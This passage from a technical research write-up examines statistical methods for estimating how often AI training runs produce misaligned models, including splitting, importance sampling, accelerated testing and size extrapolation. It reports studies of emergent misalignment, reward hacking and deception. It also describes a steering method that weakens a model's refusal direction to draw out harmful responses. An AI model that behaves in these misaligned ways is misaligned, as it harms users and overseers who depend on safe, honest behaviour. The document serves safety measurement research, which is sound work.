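Liu and colleagues also show that the same samples can be reused if the definition of the rare event changes. When they lowered the toxicity threshold for another prompt, estimates from three versions of the combined score stayed within about 2% of the new reference value. Two rival methods, which had steered the model towards the original event, gave estimates about 60% too low. Reusing samples would help with training runs, since the threshold for misalignment is partly arbitrary and researchers may want to change it.

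### What exists for training runs

Researchers have used splitting and similar methods to study existing models, where the randomness comes from sources other than training. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018) used splitting to estimate how often random inputs make a network fail. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applied it to a language model's internal activity, and *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) applied a similar method to prompts.

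No published work appears to use splitting to estimate the chance that a training run goes wrong. The closest is probably *Training neural network ensembles via trajectory sampling* (Mair, Rose and Garrahan, 2022), which treats the changing weights of a network as a random trajectory. It uses methods from the study of rare trajectories to favour those with a low total loss, producing a group of networks that make predictions together. The method is meant to train better models, so the paper does not estimate how often ordinary training would produce a given outcome.

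Cost is the most obvious obstacle. Liu and colleagues could use thousands of responses per estimate, but training ten segments at each of three stages costs as much as ten full runs, or $4.9 billion at the estimated cost of training Grok 4. Repeating the study with different scores, as Bréhier and colleagues recommend, would multiply the cost. With enough chips, though, the developer can train all the segments of a stage at once, so three stages take only about as long as one full run, plus the time for testing.

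Copies also inherit every choice made before the checkpoint. Beck and Zuev point out that splitting cannot handle uncertain model parameters because each copy must keep its parent's values. If p covers a range of learning rates or data mixes, the copies add no new learning rates or mixes, and the final models may represent only the few configurations that reached the first level.

Splitting is therefore more realistic for post-training than for a full run. A developer could start from one finished pretrained model and split only the reinforcement learning stage, where the amount of reward hacking could plausibly serve as the score. This would estimate q for that pretrained model, not p for the whole procedure.

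Researchers could first test the method on a problem where they can check the answer. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's maze agents take about 40 GPU-minutes each, so a splitting study with the compute of 100 agents would take about 67 GPU-hours. For an outcome with a probability of 1 in 1,000, direct counting would take about 2,500 GPU-hours to match the splitting study's ideal precision. With the same compute as that direct count, researchers could repeat the splitting study more than 30 times with different scores and see which, if any, gave the right answer.

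## Importance sampling over training configurations

Importance sampling lets a developer search for risky reward functions or learning rates, which splitting cannot do because it copies a run only after its configuration is set. In importance sampling, the developer trains with risky configurations more often than they would occur in practice, then gives each of those runs less weight in the estimate. No published work appears to use this method on whole training runs to estimate the chance of misalignment, but researchers have used it extensively on the responses of finished models.

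### The estimator and its variance

Let π(c) be the probability that the developer's procedure uses configuration c, and f(c) the chance that a run in that configuration is misaligned. The run-level probability for the whole procedure is the average

p = Σ π(c) f(c).

The developer draws n configurations from a different distribution, q(c), which has no connection with the q of a checkpoint in earlier sections. Each run gets the weight w(c) = π(c)/q(c), so a configuration that the developer samples ten times too often has a weight of one tenth. If Xᵢ is 1 when run i is misaligned and 0 when it is clean, the estimate is

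(1/n) × Σ w(cᵢ) Xᵢ.

The average contribution of one run is Σ q(c) × (π(c)/q(c)) × f(c). The q(c) terms cancel, leaving Σ π(c) × f(c), which equals p, so the estimate is unbiased. This requires only that q(c) be above zero wherever a run could be misaligned.

The variance follows from the average of the squared contribution. Since X² = X, it is

(1/n) × (Σ π(c)² f(c)/q(c) − p²).

To find the best q, consider moving a few runs from one configuration to another. A small increase in q(c) lowers the sum by π(c)² f(c)/q(c)² per unit. At the best q this gain is the same for every configuration, because otherwise moving runs would help. Taking square roots gives

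q(c) proportional to π(c) × √f(c).

A configuration that fails four times as often should therefore get only twice as many runs relative to its probability under π. The square root appears because the outcome still depends on the seed once the configuration is fixed. If the configuration alone determined the outcome, f would always be 0 or 1, and the best q would sample only failing configurations and give an estimate with zero variance.

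*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) uses the same rule to test finished agents, with the agent's starting conditions in place of configurations. A predictor estimates f, the chance of failure, for each starting condition. The tester draws starting conditions in the usual way and keeps each one with probability equal to the square root of its estimate. This method would also suit training, since a developer can draw and reject configurations without training any of them.

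### A flawed reward function

Suppose 99% of a company's training runs would use a sound reward function and fail 0.1% of the time. The other 1% would use a reward function with an unnoticed flaw and fail 30% of the time. The overall failure probability p is then 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.3, or about 0.4%, and about three quarters of the failures come from the flawed configuration. Twenty runs drawn from this mix would include a failure only about 8% of the time.

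The best q is proportional to π√f, which is 0.0313 for the sound configuration and 0.0055 for the flawed one, so the flawed one should get 15% of the runs. The table compares this with other choices. The last column assumes that the developer fixes the number of runs in each configuration (except in the first row) and that no run in the sound configuration fails.

| Share of 20 runs in the flawed configuration | Chance of seeing a failure | Variance, relative to ordinary sampling | 95% upper bound on p |
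|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (ordinary sampling, all runs clean) | 8% | 1 | 14% |
| 5% | 27% | 0.41 | 15% |
| 15% (best) | 61% | 0.34 | 17% |
| 50% | 96% | 0.50 | 27% |
| 90% | nearly 100% | 2.5 | 78% |

The best design cuts the variance to a third, but the estimate from 20 runs still has a relative error of 205%, compared with 353% for ordinary sampling. Reducing the relative error to 50% would take about 340 runs instead of 1,000.

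Most of the remaining variance comes from the sound configuration, where failures are rare but have a weight of 1.16, compared with 0.067 in the flawed configuration. With 20 runs, each failure in the flawed configuration adds 0.34 percentage points to the estimate, while each failure in the sound configuration adds 5.8 points, about 15 times the true p.

The gain would be much larger if the sound configuration were safer. If it failed once in 100,000 runs instead of once in 1,000, the best q would cut the variance 46-fold. Importance sampling is therefore most useful when a few identifiable configurations cause nearly all the failures.

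### Why the upper bound stays high

The upper bounds in the table get worse as runs shift from the sound configuration to the flawed one, even though the estimate improves at first. The bound has to allow for the sound configuration failing more often than expected, and only runs in the sound configuration can rule this out.

Ten clean runs in the sound configuration put its failure probability at no more than 26%. That configuration has 99% of the weight, so p could be as high as 0.99 × 0.259 + 0.01, or 26.6%, if the flawed configuration always fails. Learning that the flawed configuration fails exactly 30% of the time would lower this bound only to 25.9%.

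No other choice of configurations would help, because every configuration might have the same failure probability. Ten clean runs would then be compatible with a p of up to 26%, as before, whichever configurations the developer chose. A bound that holds for all values of f therefore cannot be lower than the ordinary one.

Lowering the upper bound on p requires outside evidence about the sound configuration. If a developer could show by other means that this configuration fails at most 0.1% of the time, p would be at most 1.1% even with no runs, because the flawed configuration can add no more than one percentage point. If the developer then trained ten runs in the flawed configuration and three failed, the upper bound on that configuration's failure rate would be 61%, and the bound on p would fall to 0.7%. Nearly all of the improvement over 26% comes from the outside evidence, just as it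 came from the prior belief θ in conservative Bayesian inference.

### A wrong guess about where failures are

The developer does not know f, so they choose q by guessing f. A wrong guess leaves the estimate unbiased, because the weights use the q that the developer sampled from, but it can make almost every individual study misleading.

Suppose a developer suspects the reward function and gives each of 100 runs a 90% chance of using the flawed reward configuration, which has 1% of the weight and fails 30% of the time. A second configuration, with contaminated data, has 2% of the weight and fails half the time, but the developer thinks it is safe and gives it only a 0.1% chance per run. No other configuration ever fails. The true p is 0.3% + 1%, or 1.3%.

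About 95% of the time, the study will include no failure from the contaminated data. The typical result is 27 failures, all from the flawed reward, and an estimate of 0.3% with a standard error of 0.05 percentage points. This looks precise but is about four times too low. In the other 5% of studies, one failure with a weight of 20 adds 20 percentage points to the estimate, which brings the average across all studies to the correct value.

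Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call this problem under-coverage and explain why the usual check does not detect it. The check computes an effective sample size from the weights, and this number falls when a few large weights dominate. But the large weights belong to failures that the study has not sampled, so they do not enter the calculation. In the example, all 27 failures have the same weight, so the check would give a perfect result.

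Drawing half the runs from π, as in ordinary sampling, and half from the guessed q keeps every weight at or below 2. Even if the guess is poor, the variance is then at most about twice that of ordinary sampling. In the earlier example with two configurations, this mixture still cuts the variance 2.8-fold. But 59% of 100-run studies would produce no failures from the contaminated data, because failures there are uncommon.

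*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* protects against a poor predictor in another way, by raising the predicted failure chance to an adjustable power instead of taking its square root. A power of one quarter, for instance, would put 4% of runs in the flawed configuration and cut the variance by a factor of 2.3.

### Forecasting misalignment from training data

A developer can base a guess on what has gone wrong before. However, a developer who knows that a particular reward function is flawed will fix it instead of sampling it. π then includes only the chance that a similar flaw goes unnoticed. As with the fine-tuning experiments, deliberately provoking the failure does not measure this chance.

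It is also hard to estimate from past projects. If a review of 50 past reward functions found one with a serious flaw, the 95% interval for the rate of such flaws would run from 0.05% to 10.6%. If 30% of runs with the flaw failed, its contribution to p could be anything from 0.015% to 3.2%. The standard error of the importance-sampling estimate does not include this uncertainty, because the formula treats π as known.

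Software that reads the training data might find risks that the developer has missed. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of more than 5,000 questions from 17 models, 32 fine-tuning datasets and 16 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and flattery. Each question asks whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will increase one kind of misbehaviour significantly, and by more than harmless fine-tuning would.

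Their best forecaster starts with an AI agent that samples 100 to 200 of a dataset's 1,000 examples and writes a short report on any corrupting patterns. A second model reads the report and scores how coherently the data push towards each misbehaviour. A logistic regression then combines four numbers: the misbehaviour's score, the dataset's highest score for any misbehaviour, how often this misbehaviour emerged in other fine-tuning runs, and how often the model already showed it.

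Chen and colleagues tested the forecaster on 426 cases in which both the model and the dataset were new to it. Misbehaviour had increased in 22% of them. The forecaster ranked a case with an increase above one without it 80.1% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Leading language models prompted directly scored between 48% and 65% on the same measure. On a test set with equal numbers of both outcomes, the forecaster was right 69.7% of the time. Its mean squared error was 0.134, compared with 0.173 for always forecasting 22%.

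Reading the data mattered most for comparing datasets. Ranking cases by the general frequency of each misbehaviour alone was correct 71% of the time. But that frequency is the same for every dataset, so within a single kind of misbehaviour it did no better than chance, while a version of the forecaster that also read the data reached 80%.

Even so, a forecaster of this quality would help little with the flawed reward function. If it correctly labelled 70% of flawed configurations and 70% of sound ones, it would flag 30% of all configurations. Most of these would be false alarms because flaws are rare, and only 0.8% of the flagged configurations would fail. The best q based on these labels would lower the variance by 9%, whereas knowing which configurations were flawed would lower it by two thirds. Using the forecaster's full probabilities instead of yes-or-no labels would do somewhat better.

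The benchmark also differs from the problem of estimating p. It covers only supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, not reinforcement learning or pretraining, and Chen and colleagues measured misbehaviour with multiple-choice questions. When they used the forecasts to remove harmful examples from real training data, the multiple-choice results often improved, but the benefit in longer simulated conversations was unclear.

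### Importance sampling of a model's responses

For a finished model, the random outcome is a response instead of a training run. Researchers sample from a modified model that misbehaves more often, then weight each response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the modified one. Language models assign a probability to every token they produce, so researchers can calculate both probabilities exactly.

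*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (April 2026) creates the modified model by steering, which means changing the original model's internal activity along a direction linked to the behaviour of interest. For harmful requests, steering partly removes the direction linked to refusal. On 313 such requests to five models, 1,000 steered samples generally gave the same probability estimates as 10,000 ordinary ones. Across the study, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling and could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 responses.

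Stronger steering produced more harmful responses, but those responses were less like the original model's, so the importance weights varied more. The researchers therefore tuned the steering on a tenth of the requests. They also mixed the token probabilities of the steered and original models, or switched back to the original model partway through a response.

In September 2026, Yang and colleagues reached much rarer events by training the modified model's weights to make the event more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. They split the variance of the estimate into two parts. One is large when the event is still rare under q, and the other is large when q samples some ways of failing too often and others too rarely. In the example with the flawed reward, the second part makes up three quarters of the variance at the best q. Only 2% of the sampled failures come from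 the sound configuration, although it accounts for a quarter of real failures.

They tested the method on 319 events, mostly the appearance of particular words in text from GPT-2 Small and the 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma-2. For single-word events in GPT-2 with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the computation needed to train the modified model. The results were quite different for more common events. The table covers four events in which GPT-2 writes three given words in order. It shows how many samples are needed for an estimate to fall within a factor of ten of the true probability 95% of the time.

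| Probability of the event | Ordinary samples needed | Weighted samples needed | Efficiency gain including training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.26% | 1,156 | 96 | 0.017 |
| 0.010% | 28,999 | 256 | 0.42 |
| 0.0030% | 99,215 | 256 | 1.4 |
| 0.00013% | 2,402,465 | 1,152 | 35 |

The first event is about as rare as misalignment in the example with the flawed reward. Importance sampling needed a twelfth of the samples but used about 60 times as much computation overall, because finding a good q took so much.

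*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (July 2026) shows that importance sampling can estimate a rare event's probability as zero when the search for a good q fails. The models always chose their most probable next token, so the randomness came from the input text. The target events had probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. Two importance-sampling methods searched for inputs that would trigger the target token, but for the rarest targets they often found none and so gave an estimate of zero.

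The study also compared splitting with a cruder method that tended to overestimate. Splitting was usually more accurate when errors in both directions counted about equally, but the cruder method did better under scoring rules that heavily penalised underestimates. A developer who worries mainly about missing a danger might reasonably prefer the cruder method.

Researchers in this field can draw thousands of samples to tune q, and often many more to check the answer. The July study used reference values from 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs. A developer with twenty training runs can do neither, and has to estimate π from judgement or a short history instead of calculating it.

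### Why seeds are harder to reweight

Importance sampling over configurations does not reduce the variation between seeds, such as that in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, where about one run in five failed. With only one configuration, every weight is 1 and the method is the same as counting failures.

The developer could treat each seed as a configuration of its own. Its probability under π is known exactly, since all seeds are equally likely. On hardware with repeatable results, though, each seed either always fails or never does, and the usual way to find out which is to train with it. Seed numbers carry no useful pattern either, so a bad seed 41 says nothing about seed 42. Without some predictor that can recognise bad initial weights or a bad data order, the best available q is the uniform one. (Training for a while and looking for warning signs is the approach taken in splitting.)

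One could also tilt the random choices made during the run, for example by making a model in reinforcement learning sample more attempts at reward hacking. Each tilted choice would need a weight, and the run's weight would be the product of these weights. Yang and colleagues point out that small differences multiply this way even over a single long response. A training run might involve a million sampled attempts. If each changed the weight at random by about 1%, the logarithm of the final weight would have a standard deviation of 0.01 × √1,000,000, or 10. The weights of different runs would then typically differ by factors of tens of thousands or more, so one or two runs would dominate any estimate.

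### Drawing a trained network at random

*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) uses importance sampling on a network's weights to estimate the probability that random initial weights, with no training, would behave like a particular trained network. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, the estimate is about 1 in 10^360,000,000. This probability is not p. Training routinely turns random weights into a working language model, so the estimate gives no information about how often training succeeds or goes wrong.

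A simple estimator can measure the volume of the region around the trained weights where the model's predictions stay nearly the same. It starts from the trained weights and moves in a random direction until the predictions have changed by 0.01 nats on average, then repeats this in many directions and combines the distances into a volume. Because each distance is raised to the power of the number of weights, a few unusually long directions account for almost all of the volume, and random sampling hardly ever finds them. Although the estimator is unbiased, its estimates are therefore almost always too small by millions of orders of magnitude.

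Scherlis and Belrose improve the estimate by using statistics that the optimizer already keeps to sample flatter directions more often, then reweighting. An unbiased estimate that is never negative exceeds k times the true value at most 1/k of the time. Serious overestimates are therefore rare, which is why they can treat a larger result as a better one. By the same inequality, a twentieth of an importance-sampling estimate of p from training runs is a valid 95% lower confidence bound, whatever sampling distribution q the developer used, but there is no matching guarantee for an upper bound.

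The volumes could still be relevant to p if training tended to find networks in proportion to the volume around them. Scherlis and Belrose call this the volume hypothesis. They think its strongest form is probably false for real networks, but find their results broadly consistent with weaker forms. In one test, image classifiers they had trained to do badly on held-out pictures occupied smaller volumes than normal classifiers did. They hope such measurements might eventually help detect backdoors or scheming.

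Even if the hypothesis were true, estimating p from it would require extraordinarily precise volume estimates. If a misaligned outcome were 100 times less likely than an aligned one, the two would differ by only 2 in an exponent of about 360 million, and Scherlis and Belrose do not know how accurate their estimates are. Misaligned runs might also end in many separate regions, and a developer would have to find these and add up their volumes. For future work, Scherlis and Belrose suggest a more direct approach, measuring the volume of initial weights from which training leads to a given behaviour.

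## Extrapolating from harsher training and smaller models

A developer who cannot afford enough full runs could train under much harsher conditions than planned, or train much smaller models, then count the failures and extrapolate to the planned full run. For decades, engineers have estimated the lifetimes of durable products from tests under harsh conditions. The estimate depends on an assumed curve relating the failure rate to harshness or model size, and a few dozen training runs can't show whether that curve is right.

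### Accelerated life testing

The parts of a communications satellite may have to work for 15 years, but its builders have only eight months to test them. Escobar and Meeker (2006), in *A Review of Accelerated Test Models*, explain that engineers usually put such parts under extra stress, such as heat or voltage, so that they fail sooner. They then fit a curve relating failure to stress and extrapolate it to normal stress. In some tests, engineers record only whether each unit failed, much as a developer classifies each training run as misaligned or clean.

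The term "accelerated test" also covers using a product more often than normal. Escobar and Meeker mention a washing machine bearing with a median life of 12 years at eight loads a week. At 112 loads a week, the median falls to about ten months, assuming the bearing still survives the same number of loads. Butler and Finelli use the term this way, for running software tests faster than real time. In one of their examples, the tests run 1,000 times faster than normal operation, but finding the last bug would still take 42 years.

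Faster chips would shorten each training run without changing the failure probability p or the number of runs needed to bound it. Higher stress raises p, so failures appear within a few runs. In training, the stress could be the share of tasks with exploitable flaws, the learning rate or the number of steps.

The extrapolation is valid only if stress speeds up the same failure mechanism that operates in normal use. Escobar and Meeker describe a test of light-emitting diodes at several temperatures and two levels of current. No diode failed during the test, so the engineers projected each one's dimming forward to the point that counted as failure. But a new failure mechanism had appeared at the highest temperature and current, and including those diodes gave physically impossible estimates of life in normal use. Escobar and Meeker also quote a warning that, although speeding up failure tenfold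 is reasonable, much larger factors "tend to be figments of the imagination".

Harsh tests can also reveal weaknesses without estimating any rate. *A Statistical Perspective on Highly Accelerated Testing* describes how engineers force a few units to fail, look for the causes and improve the design. According to the paper, using such tests to demonstrate reliability also requires assuming that one known failure mechanism dominates and that stress accelerates it. Harsh training runs could likewise show a developer how a model might go wrong.

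### When milder training hides the failure

Researchers studying emergent misalignment usually make training less harsh by diluting bad data with good data. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that models became measurably misaligned only once the share of bad examples reached a threshold, which ranged from 25% to 75% depending on the subject. But an internal feature linked to a "toxic persona" was already more active at 5% bad data, when measured misalignment was still zero.

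Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that diluting insecure code with harmless conversations can leave misalignment that ordinary tests miss. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of the two, with at least three seeds per mixture. They then tested each model with ordinary prompts and with prompts that also asked for the answer as a Python string, a format that resembles the training code.

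| Model | Insecure code in the data | Misaligned answers, ordinary prompts | Misaligned answers, coding instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| | 90% | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| | 90% | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

With the coding instruction, GPT-4o's rate of misaligned responses was only slightly lower at 20% insecure code than at 90%. On some individual questions, misalignment peaked at an intermediate mixture, and this pattern held when Dubiński and colleagues trained six seeds for three of the mixtures. These are response-level rates, so they do not give p. But they show that milder training can confine a failure to certain prompts, so a developer who extrapolated from ordinary test results would miss it.

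The severity of the bad data can also change the kind of failure. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, models trained on obviously wrong advice were more likely to recommend illegal actions or give absurd answers than models trained on subtly wrong advice. A developer who makes training harsher by using more blatant bad examples may therefore see different failures from those that ordinary training would cause.

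### Three curves through the same points

Even if the mechanism is the same at every stress level, the developer has to choose a curve to extrapolate with. In this invented example, the stress is the share of training tasks with an exploitable flaw, which doubles at each level. The developer trains ten models at each of levels 1, 2 and 3, and finds 1, 4 and 8 misaligned runs.

A straight line fitted directly to the failure rates would soon go below zero. Analysts therefore transform the rates, fit a straight line to the transformed values, and convert the result back to a probability. Three transformations are common:

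- **Probit** converts a failure rate to a position on a bell curve. It suits a situation in which each run has its own tolerance for stress and the tolerances follow a bell curve.
- **Logit** is ln(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. A straight line means that each level multiplies the odds of failure by the same factor.
- **Complementary log-log** is ln(−ln(1 − p)). It suits a situation in which any one of many independent triggers can cause failure, and each level multiplies the expected number of triggers by the same factor.

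The table shows the probabilities from a least-squares line on each scale.

| Stress level | Exploitable tasks | Misaligned runs | Probit | Logit | Complementary log-log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40% | 8 of 10 | 80% | 80% | 82% |
| 2 | 20% | 4 of 10 | 41% | 40% | 36% |
| 1 | 10% | 1 of 10 | 9.8% | 10% | 10.7% |
| 0 | 5% | No runs | 0.9% | 1.8% | 2.9% |
| −2 | 1.25% | No runs | 0.0004% | 0.05% | 0.19% |

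The logit column is easy to check by hand. The odds of failure at levels 3, 2 and 1 are 4, 2/3 and 1/9, so each is a sixth of the one before. Continuing the pattern gives odds of 1/54 at level 0 and 1/1,944 at level −2.

The highest estimate is about three times the lowest if ordinary training is at level 0, and nearly 500 times the lowest if it is at level −2. The developer cannot tell from the runs which curve is right, because the curves almost coincide at the stress levels where there are data. Every curve is within half a run in ten of the observed results. If the logit curve were true, it would take about 700 runs at each level for the data to favour it over the complementary log-log curve by 20 to 1, and about 15,000 to favour it over the probit curve by the same margin. Escobar and Meeker warn that data from accelerated tests in general rarely reveal any but the most serious errors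 in a model, and usually provide no check near normal conditions.

The estimates also depend on the scale used for stress. If the developer fits the logit line to the share of exploitable tasks instead of the number of doublings, the estimates become 7.5% at level 0 and 5.0% at level −2. In Escobar and Meeker's example from a fatigue test of springs, using the stress variable instead of its logarithm lowered the estimated number of cycles by which a tenth of the springs would fail from 900 million to 84 million. The engineers had experience with the same kind of failure in similar materials, which favoured the logarithm, but AI developers have no comparable experience with misalignment.

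Thirty runs also leave the fitted line quite uncertain. Even if the logit curve is right, the 95% upper bound at level 0 is about 13%, compared with 9.5% from thirty clean runs at that level. At level −2, the bound is about 2.7% with the logit curve and 4.9% with the complementary log-log curve. Harsh training can therefore give a tighter upper bound than clean ordinary runs, but only when ordinary training is far below the tested stress levels, where the choice of curve matters most.

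Toxicologists have the same problem when they infer the danger of low doses from the effects of high ones. *Bacterial Cooperation Causes Systematic Errors in Pathogen Risk Assessment* tested the usual method on data from 2,073 larvae exposed to bacteria. The researchers set aside the lowest-dose results, fitted two standard curves to the rest, and used the better one to estimate the low-dose risk. They attribute the resulting errors to cooperation between the bacteria, which violates the assumption that each bacterium acts independently.

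When toxicologists do not know the mechanism, they can default to a straight line from the observed effects down to zero dose, with no safe threshold. Most participants in a meeting described in *State-of-the-Science Workshop Report* favoured this approach. In the training example, a line from level 1 to zero dose gives 5% at level 0 and 1.25% at level −2. Applying the same method to the upper bound at level 1, which is 39% after one failure in ten, gives upper bounds of 20% at level 0 and 4.9% at level −2.

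Those bounds hold for any curve on which p falls at least in proportion to the share of exploitable tasks. That assumption can fail. With the coding instruction, GPT-4o's misalignment fell by only a tenth when the share of insecure code fell by more than three quarters. The assumption would also fail if misalignment had another cause, unrelated to the stress. If such a cause affected one run in 200, p at level −2 would be at least 0.5%, ten times the logit estimate, and the thirty harsh runs would almost certainly not reveal it.

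### Training loss as a measure of stress

The learning rate and the number of steps both affect how thoroughly a model learns its training data. A developer might therefore replace them with a single measure of stress, the model's loss on that data. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* compared this loss with misalignment in Qwen and Phi-4 models fine-tuned on narrow datasets such as risky financial advice. In most cases, misalignment rose by roughly the same amount each time the loss fell by a given factor.

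The researchers also tried to break the link between loss and alignment by training one Qwen model on the financial advice with various learning-rate schedules. Runs with lower loss still tended to be less aligned. The correlation between loss and alignment score was 0.84 on 320 questions about harmful topics and 0.51 on 200 general questions. In some pairs of runs, the one with the lower loss was better aligned. The largest such difference was about 17 points out of 100 with 24 questions but about 4 points with 200 or more, so the larger exceptions were probably due to testing too few questions.

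Loss takes little compute to measure and changes continuously, so it is convenient for extrapolation. However, the study relates it to a model's average score, not to the share of runs that become misaligned. In some cases, including Phi-4 on the financial advice, the loss fell quickly and then levelled off, leaving little range for fitting a curve. The link also concerns loss on data already known to cause misalignment.

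### From small models to large ones

Developers can fit a curve to the failure rates of small models and extend it to large ones, as they do with stress. They expect failures to become rarer as stress decreases, but as models grow, the failure probability may rise, fall or stay at zero until some minimum size. Zhao and colleagues saw the last pattern in small models' chance of learning an ability.

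Schreiber and Goldstein report that larger models were more prone to emergent misalignment. The correlation between model size and loss of alignment was 0.67 across 13 models, including GPT-4o, trained on insecure code, and 0.90 across 12 models trained on reckless medical advice. The correlation for code depended mainly on models with more than 200 billion parameters. The two smallest models showed almost no effect, and one 20-billion-parameter model was better aligned after training on insecure code than after training on secure code.

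Schreiber and Goldstein also cite a study of models with 1 to 32 billion parameters in which larger models tended to be less misaligned, though the trend was not statistically significant. A developer extrapolating from those models might have expected the largest ones to be the safest.

Size also accounts for only 45% of the variance between models (a correlation of 0.67). Two versions of DeepSeek-V3.1 with the same number of parameters had average differences in alignment score of 1.82 and 3.74. The models came from different families, and Schreiber and Goldstein set the learning rate separately for each one, so the trend may partly reflect other factors that varied with size.

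Even a steady trend is hard to extrapolate when failures are rare. Suppose a developer trains 200 models with 1 billion parameters and 200 with 10 billion, and finds two misaligned models at the smaller size and six at the larger. If the developer fits the logit of p as a straight line in the logarithm of model size, the estimate of p at 1 trillion parameters is about 22%, but the 95% interval runs from 0.7% to 92%. That interval also assumes that the line stays straight up to 1 trillion parameters, a hundred times the largest size tested.

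### Correcting small runs with a few large ones

Multifidelity estimation combines many runs of a low-compute model with a few runs of a high-compute one, so that errors in the low-compute model do not bias the result. Chaudhuri and Willcox (2026) review its use in engineering simulations in *Enabling risk and reliability analysis in next-generation computational tools via multifidelity methods*. One approach uses the low-compute model's output as a control variate, a quantity with a known average that tends to vary with the quantity of interest. *Survey of multifidelity methods in uncertainty propagation, inference, and optimization* (2018) describes a general version with several low-compute models.

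For training, let X be 1 if a large run is misaligned and 0 if it is clean, and let Y be the same for a small run paired with it. Suppose that thousands of small runs have already established Y's average, μ. The developer trains n pairs, computes the averages X̄ and Ȳ, and estimates p as

X̄ − β(Ȳ − μ),

where β is a number chosen in advance. If the small runs in these pairs failed more often than usual, the large ones probably did too, so the formula lowers the estimate. The correction is zero on average, which keeps the estimate unbiased even if small models fail at a very different rate.

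If σ_X and σ_Y are the standard deviations of X and Y, and r is the correlation between them, the variance of the estimate is

(σ_X² − 2βrσ_Xσ_Y + β²σ_Y²) / n.

This is smallest when β = rσ_X/σ_Y, which gives

(1 − r²) × σ_X² / n.

The control variate therefore multiplies the variance by 1 − r². Ten pairs are as informative as 53 large runs when r = 0.9, but only as informative as 13 when r = 0.5.

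These figures apply when μ is already known. If the developer must also pay for the small runs, and each costs a fraction c of a large one, Chaudhuri and Willcox's formula becomes (√(1 − r²) + r√c)². When c is 1%, the variance falls to 28% of its original value if r is 0.9. If r is 0.1, it rises to 101%, so the developer would do better to spend the whole budget on large runs.

Chaudhuri and Willcox explain that to estimate a failure probability, the two models must predict failure for the same inputs. Engineers can give both simulations the same load or temperature. Giving two training runs the same seed does not have the same effect because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, the initial weights it produces have no meaningful relation between model sizes. A shared data order might create some correlation, but nobody appears to have measured it for misalignment.

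Pairs can also share a configuration. In the earlier example, 1% of configurations had a flawed reward function and failed 30% of the time, while the rest failed 0.1% of the time. Even if small models failed at exactly these rates, r would be only 0.22 and the variance would fall by 5%. Training many small models in each configuration would raise the reduction to 22% at most, because the rest of the variation comes from seeds.

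The correlation is also limited if small models fail more often than large ones. Suppose large runs fail 1% of the time, small runs fail 10% of the time, and every large failure is paired with a small one. Nine in ten small failures then have no matching large failure, so r is 0.30 and the variance falls by only 9%.

A handful of large runs cannot establish r for a rare event. If p is 1%, there is a 90% chance that none of ten large runs will fail, and a correlation is undefined when one of the variables never changes. If one of the ten large runs and one of the ten small runs fail, the estimated correlation is 1 if they are in the same pair and −0.11 otherwise. Seeing ten large failures would take about 1,000 large runs, which would be enough to estimate p directly.

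Assuming a value for r does not solve the problem, because the estimate of p then depends entirely on the assumed relationship between the models. If all ten pairs are clean and μ is 1%, the estimate is β × 1%. A bound that holds for any r has to allow for large runs that fail when their small partners do not. With ten clean pairs, the chance of this could still be as high as 26%. Adding μ gives an upper bound on p of 27%, slightly worse than the 26% the developer would get by ignoring the small runs.

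Correlations between continuous scores are easier to estimate. If the misalignment scores of ten pairs had a correlation of 0.9, the 95% interval would run from about 0.62 to 0.98. Small models could then help estimate the average score of large models, although we can learn little about rare misaligned runs from an average.

Chaudhuri and Willcox prefer importance sampling when failures are confined to a small region of the inputs. The faster model then helps choose which inputs to test, and the slower model determines whether they fail. In training, a developer could use small models to identify risky reward functions or data mixes, use those in the few full-scale runs, and then reweight the results.
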